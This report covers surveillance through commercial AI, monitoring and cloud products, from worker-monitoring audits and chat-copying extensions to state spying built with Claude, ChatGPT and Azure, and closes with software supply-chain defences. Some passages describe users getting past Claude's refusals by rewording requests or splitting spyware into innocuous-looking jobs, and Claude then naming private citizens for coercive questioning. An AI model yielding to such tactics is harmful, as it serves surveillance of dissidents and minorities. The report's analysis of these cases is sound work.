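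The case for calling the other three products AI is weaker. The vendor of Kickidler, now sold as KeepActive, calls it employee monitoring software in a statement on the attacks and doesn't mention AI. Bonnefoi and colleagues describe Controlio the same way. The Net Monitor functions that Huntress lists, such as screen viewing and remote control, don't require AI. The three vendors may also advertise AI features, but no investigator connects them with the attacks.

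The criminals used Teramind, an AI product, as spyware, but investigators don't report any use of its AI features. The scam relied on Teramind's keystroke and screen recorder, stealth mode and account system, all of which would work without a language model.

AI could still make such recordings more useful to a thief. Someone who secretly watches 50 people for a week collects far more video than he can view. An assistant that summarises each person's day could help him quickly find the ten minutes when one of them opened a bank account. Timmy offers employers much the same service, but neither Malwarebytes nor Kohen says whether the criminals' accounts included it.

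## Audits of what workplace and assistant products collect

Employers install most monitoring software openly, unlike the criminals who hid Teramind from their victims, and people usually choose to add AI assistants to their browsers. Even so, workers and users may not know what data these products collect or who receives it. Researchers can find out by running a product on a test device and reading the data it sends.

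Apps encrypt their traffic, so an observer on the network normally sees only where it goes. To read the contents, researchers place a program between the app and the internet and set the test device to trust it. The program decrypts each message, records it and passes it on.

Researchers can then compare the traffic with what people were told. They can check whether people knew about the collection (notice), whether people could refuse it (consent) and whether the data was used only as people had been told (purpose).

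### Nine workplace monitoring platforms

*Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of Apploye, Buddy Punch, Deputy, Desklog, Hubstaff, Monitask, Time Doctor 2, VeriClock and When I Work. The team, led from Northeastern University and Columbia Law School, opened accounts for a boss and a worker on each platform. They used the desktop and mobile versions and captured the traffic with the free program HTTP Toolkit, according to Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026).

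All nine platforms sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, to outside companies within a single session. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 instances. The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin. Some platforms sent email addresses to as many as six companies. Email addresses are useful to data brokers because other companies sell services that match them to people's home addresses and phone numbers.

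The researchers call all of this "worker data", but 76 of the 121 instances involved managers' accounts and 45 involved ordinary workers' accounts. Sharing was more common on the platforms' websites than in their mobile apps (104 cases versus 39, with some counted in both).

The platforms also sent data such as people's device, network address and the pages they visited to a total of 145 outside domains, including one owned by the Russian search company Yandex. Each platform contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Northeastern University overstated the results when it announced that the platforms shared data with "hundreds" of data brokers and big technology companies. Google owns at least two of the 145 domains, and another belongs to Stripe, which processes payments.

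Only Hubstaff and Time Doctor publicly named the companies that receive data, and the researchers saw data go to companies missing from those lists. Three of the nine platforms could also track a worker's precise location while the app was in the background, possibly after the worker had clocked out. The tests did not establish how many employers use this feature.

### The vendors' replies

Four vendors replied to the researchers before publication, but not all of them addressed the findings. The vendor When I Work asked for the findings again, and Time Doctor's first reply came from a chatbot.

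Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, disputed the result, saying the researchers had apparently confused marketing cookies on the company's public website with its secure employee application (Feiner, 2026, *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*). Stephanie Nguyen, one of the study's lead authors, replied that the team had followed a worker's whole visit from the click on "Log In", and that names, emails and company names went out whenever anyone used the application. The captured messages could settle the dispute because they should show which page sent each one.

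Time Doctor said it shares no screenshots, activity records or web usage with advertisers or data brokers, but does use Meta's tools for advertising. The statement is compatible with sending Meta a worker's name or email address, and conflicts with the study only if the "web pages visited" that the researchers recorded include pages outside Time Doctor's own site.

The study cannot show how the recipients used the data. Some may have needed it to run a help chat or take a payment, and a contract may forbid them to use it for anything else. Others may have added it to advertising profiles. The researchers warn of a "worker reputation economy" in which a person's monitoring data could affect later job applications, but they have not traced anyone's data that far. Nguyen told Feiner that the team wants to trace the data further. The method can also miss sharing, because a vendor can pass data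 on from its own servers, where the transfer can't be observed from a test device.

### AI assistants in the browser

In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues used the same kind of interception on ten AI assistants for the Chrome browser. The assistants had nearly 11 million installations in total. The researchers opened 20 websites with each assistant, half of them private pages such as a health portal, a mailbox and a tax form, then asked it to summarise each page and answer a question about it.

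All the assistants sent requests to their makers' servers except ChatGPT for Google, which sent them straight to ChatGPT. The table compares what some of the makers declared they collect with what the researchers saw.

| Assistant | Data its maker declared | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Harpa | Personal details, activity, browsing history, website content | The full page on all 20 sites, and page addresses sent to the analytics company Mixpanel |
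| Merlin | Personal details, location | Page content and form entries, and users' questions sent to Google Analytics |
| MaxAI | Personal details, activity | Page content, and page addresses sent to Mixpanel |
| Sider | Personal details, website content | Page content, and user identifiers sent to Google Analytics |
| Perplexity | None | The page's address and the user's question |

Someone who asks an assistant to summarize a page should expect it to read that page. The researchers found no sign that any of the ten assistants recorded clicks or scrolling in the background, although Sider and an extension called Copilot (not Microsoft's) answered automatically when the user ran a web search. Merlin came closest to spyware because it collected a Social Security number that a researcher had typed into a tax form, which few people would expect a summary to require.

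Harpa's maker declared that it collected website content, but its page in the Chrome store also said that it did not "collect or sell userdata". An assistant can work with less data. Perplexity's server fetches the page separately, so it can summarise a news article but can't open a page that requires the user's password.

The US laws HIPAA and FERPA don't normally cover an extension that a patient or student installs, because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and FERPA binds schools. Health and student records can therefore lose much of their legal protection once the extension has copied them. Vekaria and colleagues say that collecting these records clearly violated both laws, which is doubtful for the same reason.

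The researchers also tested whether the assistants build profiles of their users. They posed as a rich man from southern California who liked horses, dropped hints, and then asked each assistant yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?" When the hints were in searches or chats, four assistants answered all five questions correctly, even in a new browser tab. The evidence from ordinary browsing is weaker. Sider and Monica gave correct answers about the user's age group and interests after he visited relevant pages, but they gave the same answers in a control test with no hints.

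### Extensions that copied AI conversations

Browser extensions can also read and copy what people type into ChatGPT and similar services. In the known cases, users' chances of finding out depended on whether the extension was malicious from the start, changed later, or disclosed the copying in its terms.

In December 2025 the security company OX Security exposed two Chrome extensions that were malicious from the start and imitated a genuine AI sidebar from a company called AITOPIA. According to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, the extensions sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations, and the addresses of all their open tabs, to an outside server every 30 minutes. They had asked for permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", so users who clicked "yes" did not consent to this copying. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing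 AI Chats* reports that the two extensions had more than 900,000 downloads and are no longer in the Chrome store.

Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with six million Chrome users, began collecting AI conversations on 9 July 2025, when its publisher released version 5.5.0, which Koi later examined. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude or another AI service, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script replaced the browser's normal functions for sending and receiving data with its own, so every prompt and answer passed through it. The extension then sent copies to Urban VPN's servers, even when the VPN was switched off. Users could stop this only by removing the extension.

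Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so existing users got the new code. Someone who had carefully checked the extension before installing it in June would have found no trace of the copying. Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher and put the total at over eight million users. That total is the number of people exposed, many of whom may never have used an AI service in that browser.

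People who installed Urban VPN after the update received some notice. The set-up screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" and said the extension processed it to protect the user. The privacy policy said that the company collected prompts and answers and disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The extension was therefore undisclosed spyware for people who installed it in June, though people who installed it in August had been told about the collection, at least on paper. The disclosures were still misleading, because the set-up screen and the policy gave different purposes, and the publisher declared in the Chrome store that it did not sell data outside approved uses.

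Koi observed the conversations going to Urban VPN's servers. Its claim that the company sold them is based on the privacy policy and the company's links to BiScience, a data broker. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which requires a review. By 18 December 2025, Urban VPN and its three sister products were gone from the Chrome store, but the Edge versions were still available without the badge, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025).

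### Meeting recorders and the Otter.ai case

A meeting recorder collects data from people who never chose the product. According to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*, Justin Brewer had no Otter.ai account when he joined a Zoom call in February 2025 on which the company's note-taker was running. He sued in a federal court in California that August, seeking to represent other participants too. In his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), he accuses the company of recording private meetings without everyone's consent and using the conversations to train its AI. Otter denies wrongdoing, according to Open Class Actions' *Otter.ai Recording Privacy Class Action (2026 Update)* (2026).

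The case is now part of a combined lawsuit, *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee allowed its central claims to proceed under federal and Californian wiretapping law and an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026). She dismissed the claims of unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling does not establish that Otter did what they allege.

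The case against Otter depends largely on whether the law treats it as a tool of the person who switched it on or as a separate eavesdropper. In an earlier case, a customer who phoned Domino's sued ConverseNow, whose AI takes the pizza chain's orders. Judge Susan Illston let that case proceed in August 2025 under what Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) calls the "capability" approach. This approach treats a vendor as a third party if it could use the recordings for its own purposes, such as training an AI model, even without proof that it did. But courts have ruled both ways in similar cases, and Holland & Knight (2026) finds no clear rule yet.

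Otter's note-taker at least appears in the meeting as a visible participant. Granola, another note-taking company facing a lawsuit, sends no such bot, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks Otter is in a stronger position on whether participants had notice. But people who see the bot learn only that someone is taking notes, not that their voices may train a commercial model.

### Employers that find new uses for work data

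An employer can also repurpose data from an ordinary work system in ways people don't expect. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a teacher's account of a college where administrators read students' essays, and her comments on them, through the software students used to submit their work. Some essays were about abuse and eating disorders. She says the college told staff that students should not know about this.

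Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which began in April 2026, recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, to train AI agents to use computers. Meta told staff about this purpose in internal memos and said it would record only certain work-related apps and websites, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), which cites Reuters. Participation was reportedly mandatory for most staff.

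Meta paused the programme on 22 June because employees throughout the company could read the collected data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Outlook Business (2026), citing Reuters, says an employee had reported the flaw and Meta's first repair had failed. Meta confirmed the pause to Business Insider and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data, Tom's Hardware reports.

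The recording doesn't meet the definition of spyware, because staff knew about it. But they had agreed at most to let their data be used to train a model, not to let colleagues read their keystrokes. Screenshots can also capture messages from people outside Meta, who were not sent a memo about the recording.

### Anthropic's allegation against Moonshot

In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had passed its customers' requests to Claude. If so, people who thought they were writing only to Moonshot were also sending their text to Anthropic, an American company. The claim is unproven, and the two companies are competitors.

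Anthropic had made a different accusation in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. A company can write the questions for that purpose itself, so the accusation doesn't necessarily involve customers' data. Moonshot had not publicly responded to the accusation when TechInformed covered the story.

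One possible test of the September claim is to send Kimi distinctive, harmless sentences and have Anthropic search its records for them. Intercepting traffic on a customer's computer would not test the claim, since it would show only a request going to Moonshot.

### Notice, consent and purpose in law

| Case | Notice | Chance to refuse | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine monitoring platforms | Seven vendors named no recipients | Little, without risking the job | Ran the service, but some data reached advertising companies |
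| Merlin | Did not declare website content | Yes, for anyone who knew | Answered questions, but also fed analytics |
| AITOPIA imitations | False | None | Theft of conversations |
| Urban VPN, installed before July 2025 | None at installation | Only by removing it | Changed from privacy to marketing |
| Urban VPN, installed later | In the privacy policy | All or nothing | Presented as protection, used for marketing |
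| Otter.ai, as alleged | A visible bot at most | Leaving the meeting | Note-taking, then AI training |
| Meta | Yes | Little | AI training, as stated, until the data was exposed |
| Moonshot, as alleged | None, if customers expected only Kimi | None | Answered requests through an undisclosed company |

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of these cases if the people concerned are in the EU. An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. It must tell people what the data is for and who will receive it, collect no more than it needs, and not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. It must usually also assess the risks in writing before it starts intrusive monitoring. Separate EU rules generally require consent before a program reads information from someone's device, unless the program needs that information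 to provide a service the person asked for.

Consent is one possible legal basis, but employers can seldom rely on it because regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse. An employer more often has to show that its interest in monitoring outweighs the intrusion. A vague warning isn't enough either. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, a non-EU court whose rulings bind all EU members, found that Romania had failed to protect a worker whose employer had read his private messages. It reached this finding partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether he knew in advance how extensive the monitoring would be.

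The United States has no general federal privacy law, so workers' rights depend heavily on their state. Bussewitz lists New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine among the states that require employers to tell workers about monitoring. Maine also bans visual monitoring in workers' homes and private vehicles unless the job requires it. Elsewhere, workers may struggle to find out whether they are being monitored. Even Microsoft Office and Zoom have features that employers can use for tracking, and it can be hard to tell whether they are on.

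Recording a conversation is more tightly regulated. Federal law generally allows it if one participant agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, which is why so many of these lawsuits start there. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects voiceprints. Even where no privacy statute applies, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including vendors that collect data they promised not to collect.

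Nguyen and her colleagues want lawmakers to go further and ban the sale or sharing of workers' data. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*, a statement from one of the institutes behind the study, argues that relying on notice and consent has repeatedly failed. The table gives this argument some support, since Meta's staff had clear notice and still couldn't easily refuse. But a ban on all sharing would also stop a vendor from using an outside company to store data or take payments. A workable law would have to allow those uses and forbid the recipients to do anything else with the data. To enforce it, regulators would need access to the recipients' records.

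## State surveillance built with commercial AI and cloud services

A government agency can use an ordinary AI or cloud service to watch people who have never signed up to it. The service can write the surveillance software, analyse material the agency has collected, or store and process that material.

Suppose a police force wants to monitor a protest movement. It could use a coding assistant to write a program that copies the protesters' posts, and the assistant's provider might never see a protester's name. It could use a language model to read the posts and list the organisers, and that model's provider would receive the posts. It could store everything on computers rented from a cloud company, which might know little more than how much space the police use.

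Closing the account also affects each role differently. A finished program keeps running without the assistant that wrote it. Analysis stops until the police find another model, and they have to move stored data to another company's computers.

### Software written for Mali and Iran

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. In the largest, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to design and write a system called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service. The system covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and phone calls. It can also recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards and flag people who use encryption.

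Malian law requires a court order for the release of some of these records. The consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part of the program that writes a dossier on any phone number, so an officer can request a dossier without showing an order. The system writes the dossiers with models other than Claude that run on local computers, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's work with Claude but not the surveillance.

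Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units in Iran. One unit, in Qom, used Claude to build tools for matching phone numbers to names and unmasking users of messaging apps. It also built a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social network users. Anthropic doesn't say clearly who installed the extension. The disguise suggests that victims did, which would make it spyware. But Anthropic also says a member of the unit used it to harvest identities in bulk, which he could have done from his own browser.

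The other unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman, a case system that both units supplied with data. A person's file in Arman held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". The unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year.

A separate Iranian user built what was clearly spyware, a Windows program that took screenshots and recorded keystrokes while the Telegram messaging app was in use. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small jobs that each looked like ordinary web development. Anthropic says the user built and tested the tools with Claude but did not use it to run live operations. The company doesn't say whether the user worked for the state.

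### Claude as an intelligence analyst

In the Chinese cases, Claude mostly read, translated and summarised material the users had gathered by other means. One user was trying to recruit informants in Syria to report on army units made up of Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of China. He had copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into profiles of people who might be open to recruitment, for example because they were short of money. The user also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure.

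The user didn't speak Arabic. Claude drafted his messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and took the role of an Arabic-speaking expert to check the deception for mistakes. It declined several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

Three other accounts were used for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", meaning the suppression of unrest and dissent. A city's cyber police used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a police academy student, but after he reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A state security bureau asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver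 and wrote a manual so colleagues could use Claude in the same way.

Another operation compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Anthropic writes in its introduction to the surveillance cases that a religious affairs unit once made up of many teams had shrunk to one office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeats the claim. The case study describes one operator running four lines of work, but its text includes no monthly total or earlier staff numbers. Anthropic doesn't give a source for the claim, which may come from something the user wrote.

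Claude also helped pick targets from large collections of posts. One of the Iranian units analysed 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In June, Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial product to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time, and Claude returned a confidence rating with each judgement. Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage.

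Much of this material was public, but using Claude to analyse it was still repurposing, because Anthropic's rules forbid covert profiling. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was doing more to make state surveillance cheaper and more efficient than to change whom governments target.

### How sure Anthropic is about who did it

Intelligence analysts often attach a low, medium or high rating to their conclusions. Anthropic does this in three of the seven main cases.

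| Case | Claude's main role | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakana 360, Mali | Writing software | A consultant working with state intelligence | None ("likely") |
| Arman, Iran | Writing software, some analysis | Two units tied to paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Analysis and live translation | A contractor for Chinese state security | Low |
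| Religious groups | Analysis | An operation aligned with the Chinese government | None |
| "Stability maintenance" | Analysis | People linked to city police and state security | None |
| Monitoring of dissidents and foreign news | Analysis | A contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium |
| Social media profiling in Iran and the Gulf | Analysis, writing fake posts | S2T, a surveillance company, or someone acting for it | None |

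The low rating in the Syrian case applies only to whether the user was a contractor or a state agency. Anthropic gives no rating for its view that the operation served the Chinese government.

The evidence often came from the users themselves. In the religious case, one user said he was an information security officer for the Chinese state, and others used the templates and vocabulary of Chinese security offices. That is good evidence of the kind of work they did, but a contractor might exaggerate his official connections to impress a client. The S2T case has some outside support, because in 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar S2T product, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files.

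Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed any of these surveillance operations. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic says it found those accounts through automated safeguards and staff investigations. It may have found the surveillance accounts the same way.

China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the report and opposed smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

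### OpenAI's cases since February 2025

OpenAI had published a similar case 19 months earlier, in *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025). It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users were promoting a tool for monitoring social media. According to their sales material, the tool looked for posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights protests abroad, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT help write the sales pitch and fix the code. The tool appeared to run on other models, and the code referred most often to Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI couldn't verify the sales claims or tell whether anyone had used the tool.

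*PRC-linked abuse* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes two users who asked ChatGPT for help planning monitoring systems. One wanted project plans for a social media "probe". The other wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any government body had used either system.

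OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user who repeatedly asked ChatGPT to polish his progress reports. OpenAI links him to Chinese law enforcement. These progress reports described campaigns to silence critics at home and abroad, with 300 operators in his province alone, and mentioned Chinese models running on local computers. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

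OpenAI checked some of his claims against public evidence. For example, he had written that operators faked a dissident's death with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported such a hoax in 2023. The report confirms the hoax and makes his account more credible, although he could have read about it in the news.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the most recent of these surveillance cases in one paragraph. A user asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect posts by "key persons", store them and send out risk warnings. The model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing data but didn't explain how to collect it. The user's vocabulary suggested a connection with China's police, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the user's group belonged to.

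ChatGPT had a smaller role in all of these cases than Claude did in Mali or Syria. Each company chose which cases to describe, so this doesn't mean that people misuse ChatGPT less for surveillance.

### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

The main case of cloud storage used for surveillance involves Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic eavesdropping agency. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that the unit had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, since 2022. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

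Israel could already intercept calls in Gaza and the West Bank, but Unit 8200's own servers didn't have room to store everyone's. With Azure, the unit could save the calls of a whole population and later listen to those of people who hadn't been suspects when they made them. Sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour". Leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio, though it wasn't clear that all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Some sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

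Microsoft said it had no information about what the unit stored, and that its work with the unit was meant to strengthen cybersecurity. The Israeli military said that it complied with international law and that Microsoft did not work with it on storing or processing data.

In May, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review and said that storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians would break its terms of service. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the second review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some storage and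 AI services for one unit in the ministry.

This finding seems to contradict the military's denial, at least about storage. But Microsoft did not confirm that the files were phone calls. Its reviewers examined company records such as accounts, emails and internal documents, and did not open the customer's data.

Microsoft cut off the unit too late to secure the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli security official told reporters that Microsoft's decision would not damage the military's capabilities. No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign group led by current and former Microsoft workers, called the decision a significant win but objected that most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military would continue.

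In November 2025 Microsoft gave its employees a new channel for reporting possible misuse of its technology and said it would strengthen human rights checks before signing sensitive contracts. The following month the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate whether Microsoft had processed the recordings unlawfully. The council argued that moving the data out of the EU had made the case harder to investigate. Microsoft replied that the data belonged to the customer, who had chosen to move it, and that the transfer hadn't hindered its own review.

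### Why the providers' reports are hard to check

The Azure case is better supported than any of the AI companies' cases. Journalists obtained documents and sources from both sides, and Microsoft then confirmed part of their report, even though the finding embarrassed it and involved a valuable customer. For most of the Claude and ChatGPT cases, the only public evidence is the provider's own account.

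Anthropic and OpenAI publish some clues, such as web addresses and account names. These are more useful for checking propaganda, which appears in public, than a surveillance report sent to a police office. Neither company released the full conversations. Releasing them could expose the people under surveillance and teach others how to get past the safeguards, but without them outsiders can't judge whether a user was a police officer, a contractor or a student writing an essay.

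The reports can't show how common this misuse is either. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and OpenAI calls its October 2025 findings a "limited snapshot". Neither company says how many accounts it investigated for surveillance or how many bans were mistakes.

The choice of countries may also be misleading. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so users there commonly connect through a VPN, which already breaks the rules. That probably makes them easier to notice than officials in a country where the service is legally on sale. OpenAI also presents its findings as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, and Anthropic's report includes its allegation against Moonshot, a competitor. Both companies therefore have reasons to stress foreign misuse. Still, Anthropic admitted that its safeguards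 failed in several cases, which counts in its favour because it could have left that out.

A provider also cannot see what customers do after they switch to another model. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models, which they can run on their own computers, after Anthropic's safeguards made Claude too troublesome. A fall in the number of banned accounts could therefore mean that governments had stopped using AI for surveillance or that they had switched to models the provider cannot monitor.

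### Whether inspecting customers is also surveillance

Providers could catch more of this misuse by monitoring customers more closely, but they would have to read more private material. OpenAI's investigators, for instance, learned that one Peer Review user had asked ChatGPT to write his end-of-year performance review. Few people will object to that in his case, but the same methods applied to everyone would also cover lawyers, doctors and the dissidents these governments are looking for. A Uyghur journalist who asks Claude to translate a leaked police manual will use many of the same words as the police. OpenAI and Anthropic also pass some of their findings to authorities, so a wrongly suspected customer could be reported as well as banned.

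In its cyber cases, Anthropic combines automated screening with investigations by a specialist team, so staff don't have to read every conversation, though software still checks what customers write. Microsoft promises not to look at cloud customers' content, and it kept that promise even when investigating Unit 8200. Smith acknowledged the drawback when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from seeing.

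Microsoft's position protects a hospital or a newspaper that stores files on Azure, and it is the stronger of the two positions on privacy, but the company may learn of mass surveillance only if someone leaks it. A cloud provider can reduce that risk without opening customers' files. It can ask a military or police customer what a very large storage order is for, write the answer into the contract, and check it against the provider's own engineering and billing records. Microsoft used such records in its second review, but only after the newspapers had published.

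Identity checks, which some vendors of monitoring software now require, would not have stopped Unit 8200, because Microsoft knew who its customer was. They might stop a Chinese police officer who signs up to a chatbot through a VPN, but they would also shut out a dissident who hides his name from the police.

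## Security practices tested against the known incidents

Vendors and customers use about a dozen practices, including identity checks, against compromise and repurposing. Few of these have been tested in controlled experiments, but the known incidents provide a rough test of the rest. If a practice was already in place, the record shows whether it worked. Otherwise, one can only estimate whether it would have stopped the incident, and that estimate is probably too generous because the attacker might have found a way around it.

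| Practice | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Nx | Cline | Vercel | Fake Zoom update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed keys | Probably | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | – |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably | No* | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Approval by a second person | No | No* | No | No | – | – |
| Signing and provenance | If enforced | No* | If enforced | If enforced | – | – |
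| Pinned versions | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| One-day cooldown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Isolation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Probably | Partly | No | No | No | Yes* |
| Narrow permissions | Probably | Probably | Probably | Partly | Partly* | Probably |
| Approval of OAuth grants | – | – | – | – | Probably | – |
| Blocking unapproved installers | No | No | No | No | – | Yes |
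| Automated scanning | Vendor claims so | Partly* | Unknown | Unknown | – | No* |

An asterisk marks a result observed in the incident or in a test. Every other entry is an inference from the published accounts. "Partly" means the practice would have reduced the damage or closed only one of several routes, and a dash means it doesn't apply.

### Keys, approvals and signatures

The easiest practice in the table is cancelling any key that a stranger may have seen. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to the key that LiteLLM published by mistake in May, so cancelling that key would have ended the chain at the first step. LiteLLM, Aqua and Cline had all started cancelling exposed keys before they were attacked, but each left a working credential behind. One way to catch such a mistake is to try the old key after cancelling it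 and confirm that it fails, which takes a minute. Replacing a key that many programs share takes much longer, because each program stops working until someone gives it the new one.

Trusted publishing replaces a project's permanent publishing password with short-lived credentials, so there is no permanent password to steal. The project registers its pipeline with the registry, which verifies the pipeline's identity at each release and issues a token that expires within minutes. LiteLLM still had a permanent password in March, and Snyk reports that the malicious version of Trivy took it from the pipeline's settings.

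A short-lived token might not have been enough by itself, because a malicious scanner inside the publishing job could request its own. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a second change that addresses this, running scans and tests in isolated environments and making releases from a different repository. The table gives Nx and Cline only "partly" because both attackers could influence the publishing job itself. With short-lived tokens, though, Cline's attacker could not have used a token eight days after the company closed the hole. A project also has to delete its old tokens. Mistral had a registered pipeline, but PyPI accepted the malicious upload through another route.

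Trusted publishing also can't stop an attacker who has taken over developers' accounts. In the October attack, the attacker used engineers' accounts to rewrite the pipeline's instructions, and the registry accepted the result because it came from a trusted pipeline.

**Approval by a second person** is meant to make two people agree to each release, but the software can check only that two accounts agreed. If an attacker had a 1 in 100 chance of stealing any one engineer's token in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of stealing two particular engineers' tokens would be 1 in 10,000. At LiteLLM the thefts weren't independent, because the attacker used the first token to steal the other two, so the chance of getting all three was close to the chance of getting one.

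An approval that requires someone to touch a physical security key would be harder to fake, because an attacker with only a copied token couldn't touch the key. The requirement would also have to cover changes to the approval rule, or an attacker could use an owner's token to turn it off. Such rules slow people down, and IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM had relaxed its own for that reason.

**Signing.** A valid signature shows that a particular key or pipeline produced a file. After March, LiteLLM expected signing to protect users if someone stole its registry passwords, altered files in the registry or moved a version label to different code. In all three cases the attacker is outside the pipeline and can't produce the right signature. In October the attacker changed what the pipeline itself built, and the pipeline signed the result automatically, so a customer who checked the signature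 on the malicious Docker image would have found it valid. LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

Checking provenance could have helped a little more. Help Net Security reports that the build record for the Docker image named the lookalike repository, so a program that accepted only the genuine repository's exact name would have rejected the image. The attacker might then have put his code in the genuine repository, where he had owner access, but outsiders would have been more likely to see it there.

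Provenance works better against someone who uploads a file from outside the pipeline, as Nx's attacker did. But it blocks nothing unless the registry or the user's installer requires it, and npm didn't. Publishers can add it with little effort, but enforcing it would be harder on users, because their installers would refuse the many packages that lack it.

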